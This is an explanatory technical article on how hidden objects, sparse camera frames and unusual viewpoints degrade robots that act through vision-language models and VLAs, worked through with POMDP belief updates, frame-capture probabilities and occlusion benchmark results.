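# Hidden objects, sparse frames and awkward camera angles in robots that decide with language models

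## How a robot's camera images become a language model's decisions

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Since about 2023, engineers have used such models to control robots. Cameras supply the images, the model produces a decision, and motors carry it out. A model that has learned from pictures and captions on the web can recognise a mug, read a label and follow an instruction such as "clear the table", so engineers don't have to program those abilities for each task.

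The decision can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound, because the robot's current images may not show the facts the decision depends on. Engineers call this gap in information partial observability. For example, a box may be hiding the mug, or someone may have moved the mug since the camera's last picture.

These robots come in two designs. In a language-model planner, a general vision-language model looks at the images and picks the robot's next step in words or in tool calls, which are structured requests that other software can execute. Each decision usually takes seconds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also starts as a vision-language model, but its developers train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it turns images and an instruction directly into motions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) names Figure and Google DeepMind as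 companies that combine the two, using a language model for planning and a VLA for movement.

### One image through a language-model planner

*SOLVE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a current planner that uses a language model. Its real robot is a single arm with a stereo camera on its wrist and a second camera fixed in the room. At each turn, the software around the model sends it the current images, the gripper's position and a short report on how the last command went. An encoder inside the model cuts each image into small patches and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for words, so one network can process both.

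The model replies with exactly one tool call. It can move the gripper through up to five poses, query the 3D position of a few pixels, wait, or abandon the task. If the call is a movement, a motion planner computes the joint commands and the arm moves through the poses. Then the cameras deliver new images and the next turn begins. Only the latest two observations keep their images, and everything older is kept as text.

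Whoever writes the robot's software chooses which images reach the model. Sharrock and colleagues' wheeled robot captured an image at the start and end of each movement and every second in between. Hardware can also limit the choice. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), the on-board vision-language model could process one image every ten seconds, so the developers slowed the recording of images to match.

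### One image through a VLA

A VLA goes through the same stages in a fraction of a second. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) timed most of them on a physical robot running π0.5, a widely used VLA. The camera's timestamp lagged the moment of capture by 17.7 milliseconds, and the image took another 32.8 milliseconds to reach the computer, so it was already a twentieth of a second old when it arrived. The model then took 61.6 milliseconds to turn three images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into commands, and the motors took another 15.3 milliseconds to respond. The total was 127 milliseconds, not counting network transfer and queueing.

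Many systems also shrink the image before encoding it. *World Tokens* (2026), for instance, measures its VLA's speed with two camera views of 224 by 224 pixels each. If the original frame is 1,280 pixels wide and a cup's handle takes up 20 of them, the handle is three or four pixels wide after shrinking. An encoder that works in patches of 14 by 14 pixels divides the whole scene into 256 patches, and the handle fills about a quarter of the width of one.

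The vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motions predicted from one observation. Some VLAs generate the chunk one number at a time, as a language model generates words. π0.5 instead starts from random noise and refines it into 50 future actions of 14 numbers each. The standard version that Wu and colleagues timed does this in ten passes. The robot doesn't have to run the whole chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the model predicts ten actions, the robot executes five, and the next chunk replaces the rest. New images do not change a chunk while it runs. Running more of each chunk makes motion smoother and saves computation, but, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out, the robot then reacts more slowly to changes around it.

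### How often each design decides

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) timed both designs on the same 74 simulated tasks, from the last request for an image to the start of the next action. The median was 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, working as a planner, and 0.11 seconds for π0.5. The planner's time varied widely, with the middle half of tasks between 4.8 and 46.8 seconds. Although it was slower, GPT-6 Astra completed every task that π0.5 completed, and some others, on the simulated suites where they compared success. Neither model had been trained for those tasks.

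Kadam and Parsa (2026) collected published speeds for the main VLAs in *Vision-Language-Action Models* and warn that they measure different things. The table therefore shows what each figure covers.

| System | Design | Time per decision | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulation | Planner | 31.9 s | Last image request to next action | Du and colleagues |
| SOLVE, real arm | Planner | about 18 s | Length of an episode divided by its model calls, motion included | Li and colleagues |
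| Gemini Robotics | VLA | about 0.25 s | End to end, with part of the model in the cloud | Kadam and Parsa |
| OpenVLA | VLA | about 0.17 s | Reported rate of 6 decisions a second | Kadam and Parsa |
| π0.5, simulation | VLA | 0.11 s | Last image request to next action | Du and colleagues |
| π0.5, real robot | VLA | 0.06 s | Model computation only | Wu and colleagues |

An auditor should distinguish the rate of decisions from the rate of motor commands. Kadam and Parsa list Gemini Robotics at an effective 50 commands a second, but each command is based on an image at least a quarter of a second old. The model produces commands in chunks, so the robot has commands to carry out until the next chunk arrives.

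### A robot that clears a table

From here on, the running example is an invented robot with wheels and one arm, whose job is to clear a table. Its camera sits 60 cm above the floor, so it looks across the tabletop rather than down on it, and a box near the edge can hide whatever is behind it. The language model receives one image every 2 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to answer, which is quick for a planner but still more than ten times slower than π0.5. The robot's numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

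### What the robot can know from its images

The standard model of a decision-maker in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out for AI researchers in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The world is in some state s, which the robot cannot see directly. When the robot takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the robot receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). A reward for each state and action defines the robot's goal. For a robot arm, *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) treats the cameras as the observation function O, which links the state of the world to what the robot sees of it.

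Since the state is out of reach, the robot needs a belief, b, which gives the probability of each possible state in light of everything seen and done so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last observation. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

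In an example with two states, the cup is either behind the box or not. The table-clearing robot starts with a belief of 0.6 that it is. Nobody touches the cup, so the sum leaves that belief at 0.6. The robot then drives round to the side and takes a picture. We assume that from there the model reports a cup 80% of the time if one is behind the box, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if none is.

- If it reports a cup, the two products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The belief rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.50 = 0.96.
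- If it reports no cup, they are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The belief falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.50 = 0.24.

If the robot had stayed in front of the box, a report of "no cup" would have been 95% likely in both states, so the belief would have stayed at 0.6.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that tracking only the most probable state is not enough. In the example, the most probable state is the same at 0.6 and at 0.96, but at 0.6 the robot should probably look again before it reaches behind the box, while at 0.96 it can reach. A POMDP treats driving round for a better look as an action like any other, worth the effort if the information improves what the robot does next.

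Neither design normally computes this formula. A planner keeps its history as text and recent images. In *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) model their navigation robot as a POMDP but state that its memory need not be an exact belief. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs keep no history and work from the current time step. The formula still helps an auditor determine whether a robot drew the wrong conclusion from sufficient images or had images that could not have supported the right one.

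### When two situations look the same

A policy that uses only the current image must do the same thing whenever the image is the same. This is a problem, called perceptual aliasing, only when the situations behind that image call for different actions.

Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row and the goal in square 3. The other three squares look identical, so the robot can't tell from the picture which of them it is in. A move east or west succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the wall at the end of the row leaves the robot where it is. The robot should go east from squares 1 and 2 and west from square 4. If it always goes east, it reaches the goal from square 4 only when a move goes the wrong way, which takes ten attempts on average. Going west would take about 1.1 attempts.

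A robot with a belief, meaning a probability for each square it might be in, does better on the same pictures because it also uses the record of its own moves. It starts by giving squares 1, 2 and 4 equal probability. After two moves east without reaching the goal, the probability of square 4 has risen to 0.736, because two moves east from square 1 or 2 would very likely have reached the goal. The robot should now turn west.

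Suppose the robot drives round the box on the table to check behind it, finds nothing and returns to the front. Because of aliasing, its view is the same as before, so a policy that chose "check behind the box" the first time will choose it again, and may go on doing so until somebody intervenes. Kaelbling and colleagues note that fixed rules from image to action tend to get caught in such loops, and that some randomness helps a little, since the robot will at least sometimes try something else. Memory works better, but long histories take a lot of computation to process, and Kadam and Parsa add that policies trained on them can rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

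### Three ways to lose what the decision needs

If a box or the robot's own arm blocks the camera's view of the place where a cup might be, the image looks the same whether or not the cup is there. If the robot starts with a 0.6 probability that the cup is there, ten more frames from the same spot will leave it at 0.6. Only a different view, or moving whatever is in the way, can change it. Shrinking the image can also remove small details.

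A robot can also miss changes that happen between frames, even when its camera has a clear view. Suppose the robot has just seen the cup, its belief that the cup is there is 0.96, and in each 2-second gap between images there is a 10% chance that somebody takes the cup away. The belief should fall to 0.86 by the time the next image is due and, if that image never arrives, to 0.78 one gap later. More frequent images or a shorter delay between seeing and acting would help, but a better camera position would not.

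In the remaining case, the cup is in the image, but the camera views it from a height or angle that was rare or absent in the model's training data. No information is missing, and a person shown the same frame would point to the cup at once. The network fails because it learned what cups and tables look like from other positions, and what it learned does not carry over. *LeanWAM* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM, a relative of the VLA that builds on a video model, succeeded in only 16.4% of trials on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus when the camera changed.

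*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups occlusion and viewpoint under spatial understanding and treats temporal understanding, such as knowing when to look again, separately. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra was strong at planning and execution but weaker at both kinds of understanding, so a model that plans well can still fail because of hidden objects, sparse frames or awkward camera angles. Occlusion and viewpoint need different fixes, though. Peng and colleagues distinguish evidence the robot never observed, evidence it dropped when compressing its memory, and evidence it kept but could not interpret. A hidden cup and a change between frames are both cases of evidence the robot never observed, while an unfamiliar angle is closest to a failure of interpretation.

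A poorly placed camera can hide some objects and make others harder for the model to recognize. The table-clearing robot's camera, at a height of 60 cm, can't see cups behind boxes, and the model may also misread the cups in plain view if it learned mostly from cameras that look down on tables. Raising the camera would probably help with both problems. A wrist camera could reveal the hidden cup but show it from an angle that the model has never learned to use.

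## What the model misses between frames

The table-clearing robot's model gets one image every 2 seconds. The camera may record more in between, but none of it reaches the model. How much the robot misses depends on how long the relevant events last compared with the sampling interval, T, the time between consecutive images that reach the model.

### The chance that a frame catches an event

Suppose somebody reaches over the table for 0.8 seconds. The hand appears in a frame only if it arrives less than 0.8 seconds before the camera takes one. Frames are 2 seconds apart, so if the hand is equally likely to arrive at any moment, this happens 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% of the time. For an event of length d:

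P(at least one frame) = min(1, d/T)

One frame shows that a hand is there but not which way it is moving. To see direction, the model needs at least two frames, and the chance of that is lower:

P(at least two frames) = min(1, max(0, d/T − 1))

A robot is certain to capture two frames of an event only if the event lasts at least twice the interval between frames. The table-clearing robot never gets two frames of a 0.8-second reach. It would need an interval of at most 0.8 seconds to be sure of one frame and at most 0.4 seconds to be sure of two.

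An image without a hand is also weak evidence that nobody reached in. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that somebody has reached in since the last frame, and a reach has a 0.6 chance of going unseen, seeing no hand lowers that probability only to (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.375.

These formulas apply to evenly spaced frames, but on real robots the gaps vary. Frames that come every 2 seconds always catch a 2-second event. If the gaps alternate between 1 and 3 seconds, the average gap is the same, but the chance of catching the event drops to 75% because it can fit inside the long gap. An auditor can calculate this chance from the timestamps in the robot's log by taking the smaller of the event's duration d and the gap length for each gap, adding these up, and dividing by the total time.

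The formulas also assume that the timing of the event is independent of the timing of the frames. That isn't true for the arm in *SOLVE*, for example, which gets new images only after it finishes a movement. If the arm knocks over a cup and the cup stops rolling before the arm stops moving, no frame will show the cup rolling.

### How long a change can wait

If something changes just after the camera captures a frame, the robot can't respond until the next frame arrives and the model answers. The worst-case delay is therefore the frame interval T plus the latency. For the table-clearing robot, that is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.9 metres. On average, a change happens halfway between frames, so the delay is 2.5 seconds and the person covers 3.5 metres.

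If the model handles one call at a time, T can't be shorter than the latency, so this robot's worst case can't fall below 3 seconds, however fast its camera is. Reducing it further would require faster answers or overlapping calls.

Engineers can also send several frames with each call. Suppose the robot's software saves a frame every 0.4 seconds and sends the latest five every 2 seconds. Every 0.8-second reach then appears in two frames, which helps the model work out what happened. But the software still calls the model only every 2 seconds, so the worst-case delay is still 3.5 seconds, or longer if five images take more time to process than one.

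### What is lost even when a frame catches the event

A frame with a hand over the table doesn't show whether the hand is bringing a cup or taking one away, which is another case of perceptual aliasing. In *UniMem*, Osterberg, Wang and Schwager (2026) tested π0.5 on a simulated task in which an arm had to pick up a box and put it down once. The model succeeded only 52% of the time because it had trouble distinguishing picking the box up from putting it down.

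Comparing two frames can mislead the robot too. Between them, one person may take away a dirty cup and another may put a clean one in the same place. Both frames show a cup, so the robot detects no change and clears away the clean cup. Or a guest may pick up a cup, drink from it and put it back. The table looks the same in both frames, but the robot has missed the evidence that the guest is still using the cup.

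Regular motion can disappear. If identical cups stand 10 cm apart on a conveyor belt that moves at 5 cm per second, each cup moves to where the one ahead of it was every 2 seconds. The belt therefore looks stationary to a model that gets an image every 2 seconds.

### How often current systems look

Robot cameras usually take far more images than the models use. In *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), three cameras on a real robot each record 30 images a second, and the software selects frames from them 15 times a second. One version of the model gets only the latest selection, while another gets the latest five, which span about a quarter of a second. Those five can show which way a toy car is heading, but not what happened a second ago.

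VLAs that run several actions per image take in images less often. Most of the models that *MotionForge* (2026) compares use only the current images and then run 16 actions at 30 a second. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs at 20 actions a second, with OpenVLA-OFT running eight actions per image and π0.5 running five. The table converts these figures into sampling intervals and applies the capture formula to the 0.8-second reach and to a 0.2-second event, such as an object starting to slip out of the gripper.

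| System | Time between images | 0.8 s event caught | 0.2 s event caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object search on a robot's own computer | 10 s | 8% | 2% | *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search* |
| Wheeled robot with a planner, while moving | 1 s | 80% | 20% | Sharrock and colleagues |
| Most policies in MotionForge | 0.53 s | 100% | 38% | *MotionForge* |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | 0.4 s | 100% | 50% | Cui and colleagues |
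| π0.5, simulation | 0.25 s | 100% | 80% | Cui and colleagues |
| UniMem, real arm | about 0.1 s | 100% | 100% | Osterberg and colleagues |

The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) also uses slip as its example of an event that happens between the frames a VLA receives. It adds that the model can't reconstruct the slip from the next frame, because that frame contains no motion.

General vision-language models also handle video as a series of frames, and researchers who test them usually set the frame rate. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave all its models one frame per second (FPS). *RoboJudge* (2026) uses 4 FPS by default. *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second* (2025) presents F-16, a model built to process 16 FPS for up to 110 seconds, or 1,760 frames.

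### Why engineers ration frames

Every frame adds tokens, which take time and computing power to process. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports that five seconds of video came to about 4,500 tokens at 2 FPS, 9,000 at 4 FPS and 12,200 at 8 FPS for Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. At 4 FPS, one minute would be about 108,000 tokens. If a robot needs the whole minute for each decision, the time the model takes to process it adds to the worst-case delay.

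Higher frame rates can also reduce the detail in each frame. Going from 4 to 8 FPS doubled the number of frames but increased the number of tokens by only about 36%, so each frame got roughly 305 tokens instead of 450. For a robot that has to find a cup's handle, a few sharp frames may be more useful than many coarse ones.

Developers have found ways to reduce the computation that old frames require. *VLingNav* (2026), a navigation model, samples frames more sparsely the older they are, and adds a token to each one showing how long ago the robot saw it. In *Temporal Forcing*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compress each past frame to two tokens before a small network combines them. With seven past frames from each of two cameras, their VLA took 58 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 45 without history.

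### Experiments on robots

There is little evidence from robots, and most of it comes from simulation. Cui and colleagues slowed a simulated arm's control loop from its normal 20 steps a second to 5, which increased the time between OpenVLA-OFT's images from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds. On one set of tasks, the model's success rate fell from 97.0% at 20 steps a second to 60.2% at 10 and 2.2% at 5.

A slower loop changes more than the sampling interval. For example, each command moves the arm further, and the robot may run out of time. The researchers repeated the slow runs twice, once giving the model images more often and once with a longer time limit. Too few images accounted for about 78% of OpenVLA-OFT's performance loss at 5 steps a second, and the time limit for about 12%. These shares don't sum to 100% because the two causes interact. For π0.5, which already receives images more often, the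 time limit accounted for about 61%, though increasing the image rate still helped more.

Objects in this benchmark stay where they are unless the robot moves them, so the only changes the robot missed between frames were the results of its own movements. It kept acting on an outdated picture of where its arm was. Long gaps between frames can therefore be harmful even when nobody else is in the room.

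*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when something changes during a task, such as the target moving. It compared 800 pairs of simulated runs, one with the change and one without, and varied the number of actions between images from 2 to 16. The shortest interval did not work best, which suggests that sparse images were not the main problem. The VLA model X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of the runs with a change when it received an image every 2 actions, and in 39.2% when it received one every 16. π0.5 also did better with longer intervals, up to 8 actions, the most its chunks allowed. Two other models did best at 12 and 8 actions. At every setting, the change lowered success by 11 to 23 percentage points.

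These results don't show that fewer images are better in themselves, because for two of the four models, including X-VLA, the length of the predicted chunk changed along with the interval. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation from tests on a real conveyor belt. One version of the policy barely moved in the first steps of each chunk, so when it received a new image too soon, the scene was almost the same and it repeated the slow start. *SmolVLA* (2025) reports the opposite result for its own model, which succeeded significantly more often with a new observation every 1 or 10 steps than with longer intervals. Builders have to test each model to find its best interval.

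Ding and colleagues varied the spacing of past frames instead. With the number of past frames fixed at seven, lengthening the period they covered from 1.4 to 2.8 seconds raised the model's success rate in simulated trials from 78.6% to 93.6%. They then kept the period at about 3 seconds and changed the spacing, and with it the number of frames. Spacings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds gave success rates of 89.6%, 93.6% and 90.2%. A model without any history, trained for the same number of steps, reached 90.7%, so only the 0.4-second spacing did better than no history.

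Several other results suggest that old frames can get in the way:

- In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a vision-language model controls a simulated human body. Adding a few past images made little difference over 100 episodes, and adding too many made the results worse.
- In *RoboTron-Nav* (2025), a navigation model succeeded 1.8 percentage points less often when it kept every past frame than when it dropped redundant ones.
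- *HiPolicy* (2026) found that a policy did worse with observations at one fixed frequency than with a mixture of frequencies, and that a high fixed frequency hurt more than a low one.

None of these experiments varied only the sampling interval on a physical robot run by a language-model planner. HumanCLAW comes closest, but it varied how many old images the model received, not how often it received a new one.

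### Experiments with video

Researchers have tested frame rates more directly on recorded video, where they can show a model the same clip at several rates. *WatchAct* is the closest of these tests to robot planning. The model watches a video, 24 seconds long on average, of a person handling objects on a table. It then writes a plan for a robot arm, for example to put everything back where it was, and software checks whether the plan would work. *SAW-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about position, direction and routes in real-world video. In *RoboJudge*, models rate computer-generated videos of robots, and the score is a correlation with a maximum of 1.

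| Model and task | 1 FPS | 2 FPS | 4 FPS | Highest rate tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, planning | 31.5% | – | 34.5% | 34.2% (8 FPS) | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, planning | 10.8% | – | 12.3% | 11.5% (8 FPS) | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, spatial questions | 53.55% | 53.89% | 52.25% | 49.25% (6 FPS) | *SAW-Bench* |
| GPT-5.5, rating robot videos | – | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.620 (8 FPS) | *RoboJudge* |
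| Qwen3.5-9B, rating robot videos | – | 0.363 | 0.401 | no further gain (8 FPS) | *RoboJudge* |

Raising the frame rate from 1 or 2 FPS to 4 FPS improved scores by a few points at most, and raising it further didn't help. People scored 97.1% on the planning task, so the videos contained enough information for a good plan, but the models failed to use it. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, which may make better use of extra frames.

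The total number of frames has a similar effect. In *V2P-Bench* (2025), an older model, LLaVA-Video-7B, answered 50.2% of questions correctly with 4 frames per video, 53.6% with 16 and 54.8% with 128. Most of the gain came from the first 12 extra frames.

Some models get much worse with more frames. *LazySloth* (2026) used clips a few seconds long, short enough for every frame to fit in the model's input. On one set of clips, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored 47.0% at 1 FPS and 11.5% with every frame, while Gemma 4 E4B stayed about the same. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that several older models did best at around 5 FPS and much worse at 15 to 25 FPS, which it attributes to redundant frames diluting the model's attention. In *ROVER* (2025), two existing methods for tracking a robot's progress made more errors on videos of robots picking up and placing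 objects when given 240 frames of the same videos instead of 30.

The best frame rate also depends on the task. *Video Action Differencing* (2025) tested whether models could spot small differences in how two people performed the same exercise or sport. At 1 FPS, Gemini scored 5.2 points below its average across all rates, and the best rate varied by model.

*Time Blindness* (2025) tested an extreme case, using videos with patterns that are visible only over time. People recognised none of the patterns at 1 FPS, 59.4% at 10 FPS and 95.0% at 20 FPS, so the frames lacked the information at low rates. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate. These models are old by now, but the result shows that extra frames can contain useful information even when they don't improve a model's score.

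Training can help more than extra frames do. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026), raising the frame rate from 2 to 4 FPS, with the prompt and visual token limit fixed, improved the base model's score on motion questions by 0.99 percentage points. At 4 FPS, a version trained to focus on actions scored 3.31 points higher than the base model.

The capture formula gives the maximum share of events a model can report, since no model can see a hand that isn't in any of its frames. To find out how far a model falls short of that maximum, an auditor can record events of known length at the camera's full rate, then replay the recording to the model at several intervals. For the 0.8-second reach, the model should report about 40% of the reaches at an interval of 2 seconds and all of them at 0.4 seconds. If it reports only 70% at 0.4 seconds, it has failed to notice the other 30% even though they are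 in its frames, and shortening the interval further is unlikely to help.

### Choosing better frames instead of more

If extra frames use so many resources and help so little, it seems sensible to pick the informative ones. Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*, tried this at Scale, a company that sells robot training data and needs captions for it. They gave models short clips of people and robots handling objects and asked for captions such as "stack the green packet on the violet packet". Another language model judged the captions, counting one as correct only if it got the action, the object and the destination right.

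The researchers' best initial set-up got 61.0% right. It showed Gemini Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, a grid of six frames each from the previous, current and next steps, plus close-ups of the hands. The frames from the current step were evenly spaced. The researchers then tried six other ways to choose those frames, such as taking those with the most motion or those that differed most from each other, but none did better than even spacing. They suggest that an object is easiest to identify when a hand picks it up or puts it down, and at those moments little is moving. Choosing frames by motion tends to select those of an arm swinging through the air.

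Labelling each frame with its position in time lowered the score from 61.0% to 59.1%, although the researchers say such labels do help larger models. Sending the raw video instead of selected frames scored lowest, at 28.7%. They think one likely reason is that the model's own software then decides which frames to keep. A builder who sends video files to a planner also gives up control over which frames are used.

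Video helped where motion was the only clue. Adding it to the frame grids lowered the overall score to 58.5%, but raised the share of correct captions from 45% to 73% for pouring and from 48% to 61% for turning something on or off.

Scale measured these figures itself, on its own data, and they are for captioning rather than robot control. The captioning model had no deadline and saw frames from the next step, which a robot can't see when it has to act. People had also already cut the recordings into short clips around each action, so the frame-selection methods never had to find a 0.8-second reach in a long recording of an empty table, where they would help most. Osterberg and colleagues did find that a simulated robot performed much better when it saved frames at important events than when it saved one every 6 seconds, though their robot also kept written notes.

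## What happens when the target is hidden from the camera

If a box stands between the camera and a cup, taking pictures more often won't show the model the cup. To measure how much this lowers the robot's success rate, an engineer has to hide objects by a known amount and count how often the robot still completes its task. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for VLAs in simulation. They started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and created 2,000 scenes in which an added object, the occluder, blocks part of the camera's view.

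### Hiding an object on purpose

Their software reads the task description to find what the robot needs to see, which can be the object to pick up, its destination, or both. It then draws a line from the camera to that target and tries positions for an occluder along it. The occluder comes from LIBERO's object library. The software skips any object that resembles one in the task, because a second bowl in front of the first would make "pick up the bowl" ambiguous.

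Each scene must then pass three checks. The software renders it with and without the occluder, and discards it if the occluder hides too little of the target or nearly all of it. It also discards scenes in which the occluder collides with something. Finally, it replays the original demonstration, recorded without the occluder, and keeps the scene only if the same motions still complete the task. The replay doesn't depend on what the camera sees, so this check shows that the task is physically possible, but not that a robot could work out from the image where the target is.

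On a real table, an engineer can choose the size of the occluder with some geometry. If the camera is at height H above the tabletop, a wide enough box of height b at distance d hides everything on a cup at distance D below the height

h = H − (H − b) × D/d

Suppose the table-clearing robot's camera is 15 cm above the tabletop, with an 8 cm tall box 100 cm away and a 10 cm tall cup behind it, 130 cm from the camera. The box hides the cup up to a height of h = 15 − 7 × 1.3 = 5.9 cm, which is a little over half of it. A 12 cm box would hide the whole cup.

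### Measuring how much is hidden

Li and colleagues score the severity of an occlusion as the share of the target's pixels that the camera loses:

severity = (full area − visible area) ÷ full area

If a bowl covers 2,000 pixels when unobstructed and 300 remain visible, the severity is 1,700 ÷ 2,000 = 0.85. In each of LIBERO's four suites, the mildest quarter of scenes counts as "light", the middle half as "medium" and the worst quarter as "heavy". The cut-offs differ between suites, so the same bowl with the same severity can get different labels.

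| Suite | Light, up to | Heavy, above | Label for 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.60 | 0.89 | Medium |
| Goal | 0.37 | 0.82 | Heavy |
| Object | 0.58 | 0.80 | Heavy |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 0.43 | 0.80 | Heavy |

A "light" occlusion in the Spatial suite can hide more than half of the target, so comparisons between suites, or between these results and another robot's, should use the score rather than the label.

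The score treats all pixels alike. A cup's handle may be only a tenth of its area, but if the robot has to grasp the cup by the handle, hiding that tenth matters more than hiding half of the body. The score also describes only the scene at the start, and visibility changes as things move. *Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures visibility throughout a simulated run by rendering the same moment with and without the occluder.

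### Results with one camera

With a single fixed camera, the five existing VLAs that Li and colleagues tested fell from 88–96% success in the original scenes to 41–57% in the occluded ones. The last three columns group the occluded scenes by what the occluder hides.

| Model | Original scenes | All occluded scenes | Object to grasp hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
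| UniVLA | 88% | 57% | 48% | 82% | 28% |
| π0 | 89% | 49% | 41% | 71% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 48% | 35% | 78% | 17% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 41% | 29% | 67% | 13% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 41% | 30% | 68% | 10% |

UniVLA did worst in the original scenes and best in the occluded ones, so ranking models in clear scenes is a poor way to predict which will cope with a crowded table. Success fell most on longer tasks, dropping from 79–93% to 16–23% on LIBERO-10.

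Hiding the object to grasp hurt performance far more than hiding its destination. Li and colleagues attribute this to grasping needing more precision than placing. If a gripper opens to 8 cm and a cup is 6 cm wide, the gripper can be off by only 1 cm on either side. When placing the cup in a tray 30 cm wide, it can be off by 12 cm. A rough guess at the position of a half-hidden tray is therefore often good enough, but the same guess for a half-hidden cup makes the gripper miss it or knock it over.

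About 30% of the scenes with a hidden destination were heavily occluded, compared with 26% of those with a hidden object, so the destinations weren't easier to see. However, these results pool all four suites. If more of the hidden objects were in LIBERO-10, the length of those tasks would explain some of the difference.

### What a second camera adds

Li and colleagues also tested the models with a second camera on the robot's wrist. In the original scenes, it raised success by between 2.2 and 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In the occluded scenes, it raised success by between 22.1 and 45.5 points. An engineer who tests only on a clear table could easily conclude that the wrist camera is not worth installing. (The paper also proposes a remedy without extra hardware, in which the model generates the missing view itself.)

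A robot with two cameras can fail when objects are hidden from just one of them. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) made objects invisible to one simulated camera while leaving them in place and visible to the other. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, which both succeeded about 95% of the time with normal images. Success fell to between 36.0% and 57.3% when the objects disappeared from the fixed camera's images, and to between 0% and 2.7% when they disappeared from the wrist camera's. Giving the model readings of the arm's own position didn't help.

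These models had trained with both views and evidently relied on the wrist camera to guide the grasp. The one-camera models in LIBERO-Occ had probably trained without a wrist view, since they succeeded about 90% of the time in clear scenes without one. Covering the wrist camera of a robot trained on two views is therefore a different test from LIBERO-Occ, and an auditor who does this can expect a much larger drop in success rate.

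### Is it the hiding or the clutter?

An occluder also adds clutter. The model can mistake it for the target, and the arm can run into it. The replay check removes scenes in which the occluder blocks the demonstrated path, but a model that takes a slightly different path may still hit it. Separating the effect of clutter from the effect of hiding would take a control in which the same object stands beside the target without hiding it. LIBERO-Occ doesn't have one, so its drops of 31 to 52 points include both effects.

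The wrist-camera results suggest that hiding the target accounts for much of the loss, since success recovered by 22.1 to 45.5 points with the occluder still on the table. The experiment by Suh and colleagues added no clutter, and removing objects from the fixed camera's view still lowered success by at least 37 points. But it removed every object, so the model received images of an empty table, unlike anything in its training.

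*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of clutter by placing up to 12 unrelated objects in each of 6,000 simulated scenes, leaving some space around the target and never hiding more than half of it. π0's success fell from 71% in the original scenes to 47% in the cluttered ones. Across models, success fell as objects were added, up to about five, and then levelled off. It also fell steeply as more of the target was hidden, up to about 20%, and then mostly levelled off. Scenes with more objects probably also hide more of the target, and the study did not vary one while holding the other fixed.

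The results table lists π0 at 34.6% for scenes without occlusion and 12.4% for scenes with it. These figures add up to the overall success rate of 47.0%, so they appear to be shares of all scenes rather than success rates within each group. If so, the 22-point difference between them doesn't show how much occlusion lowers the success rate.

A builder can run the missing control with three versions of each scene: one with no added object, one with an object beside the target, and one with the same object in front of it. *Veo-Act* (2026) pairs its simulated scenes in a similar way, keeping the target in the same place while adding or removing a distractor. If the robot succeeded in 92%, 80% and 45% of trials in the three versions, clutter would lower success by 12 points and hiding would lower it by another 35. With 30 trials per version, the standard error of the difference would be about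 9 points for clutter and 12 for hiding, so the test would be large enough to detect the effect of hiding but not that of clutter.

### Tests on real robots

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-VLA*, tested a real arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. In three tasks, a physical object blocked about 25% of the target, which would count as light occlusion in every LIBERO-Occ suite. The table shows average success, with 30 trials per task in each condition.

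| Model | Target in the open | About 25% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 28% | 7% |
| Seer | 45% | 22% |
| Comparison model with training on whole-scene geometry | 57% | 28% |
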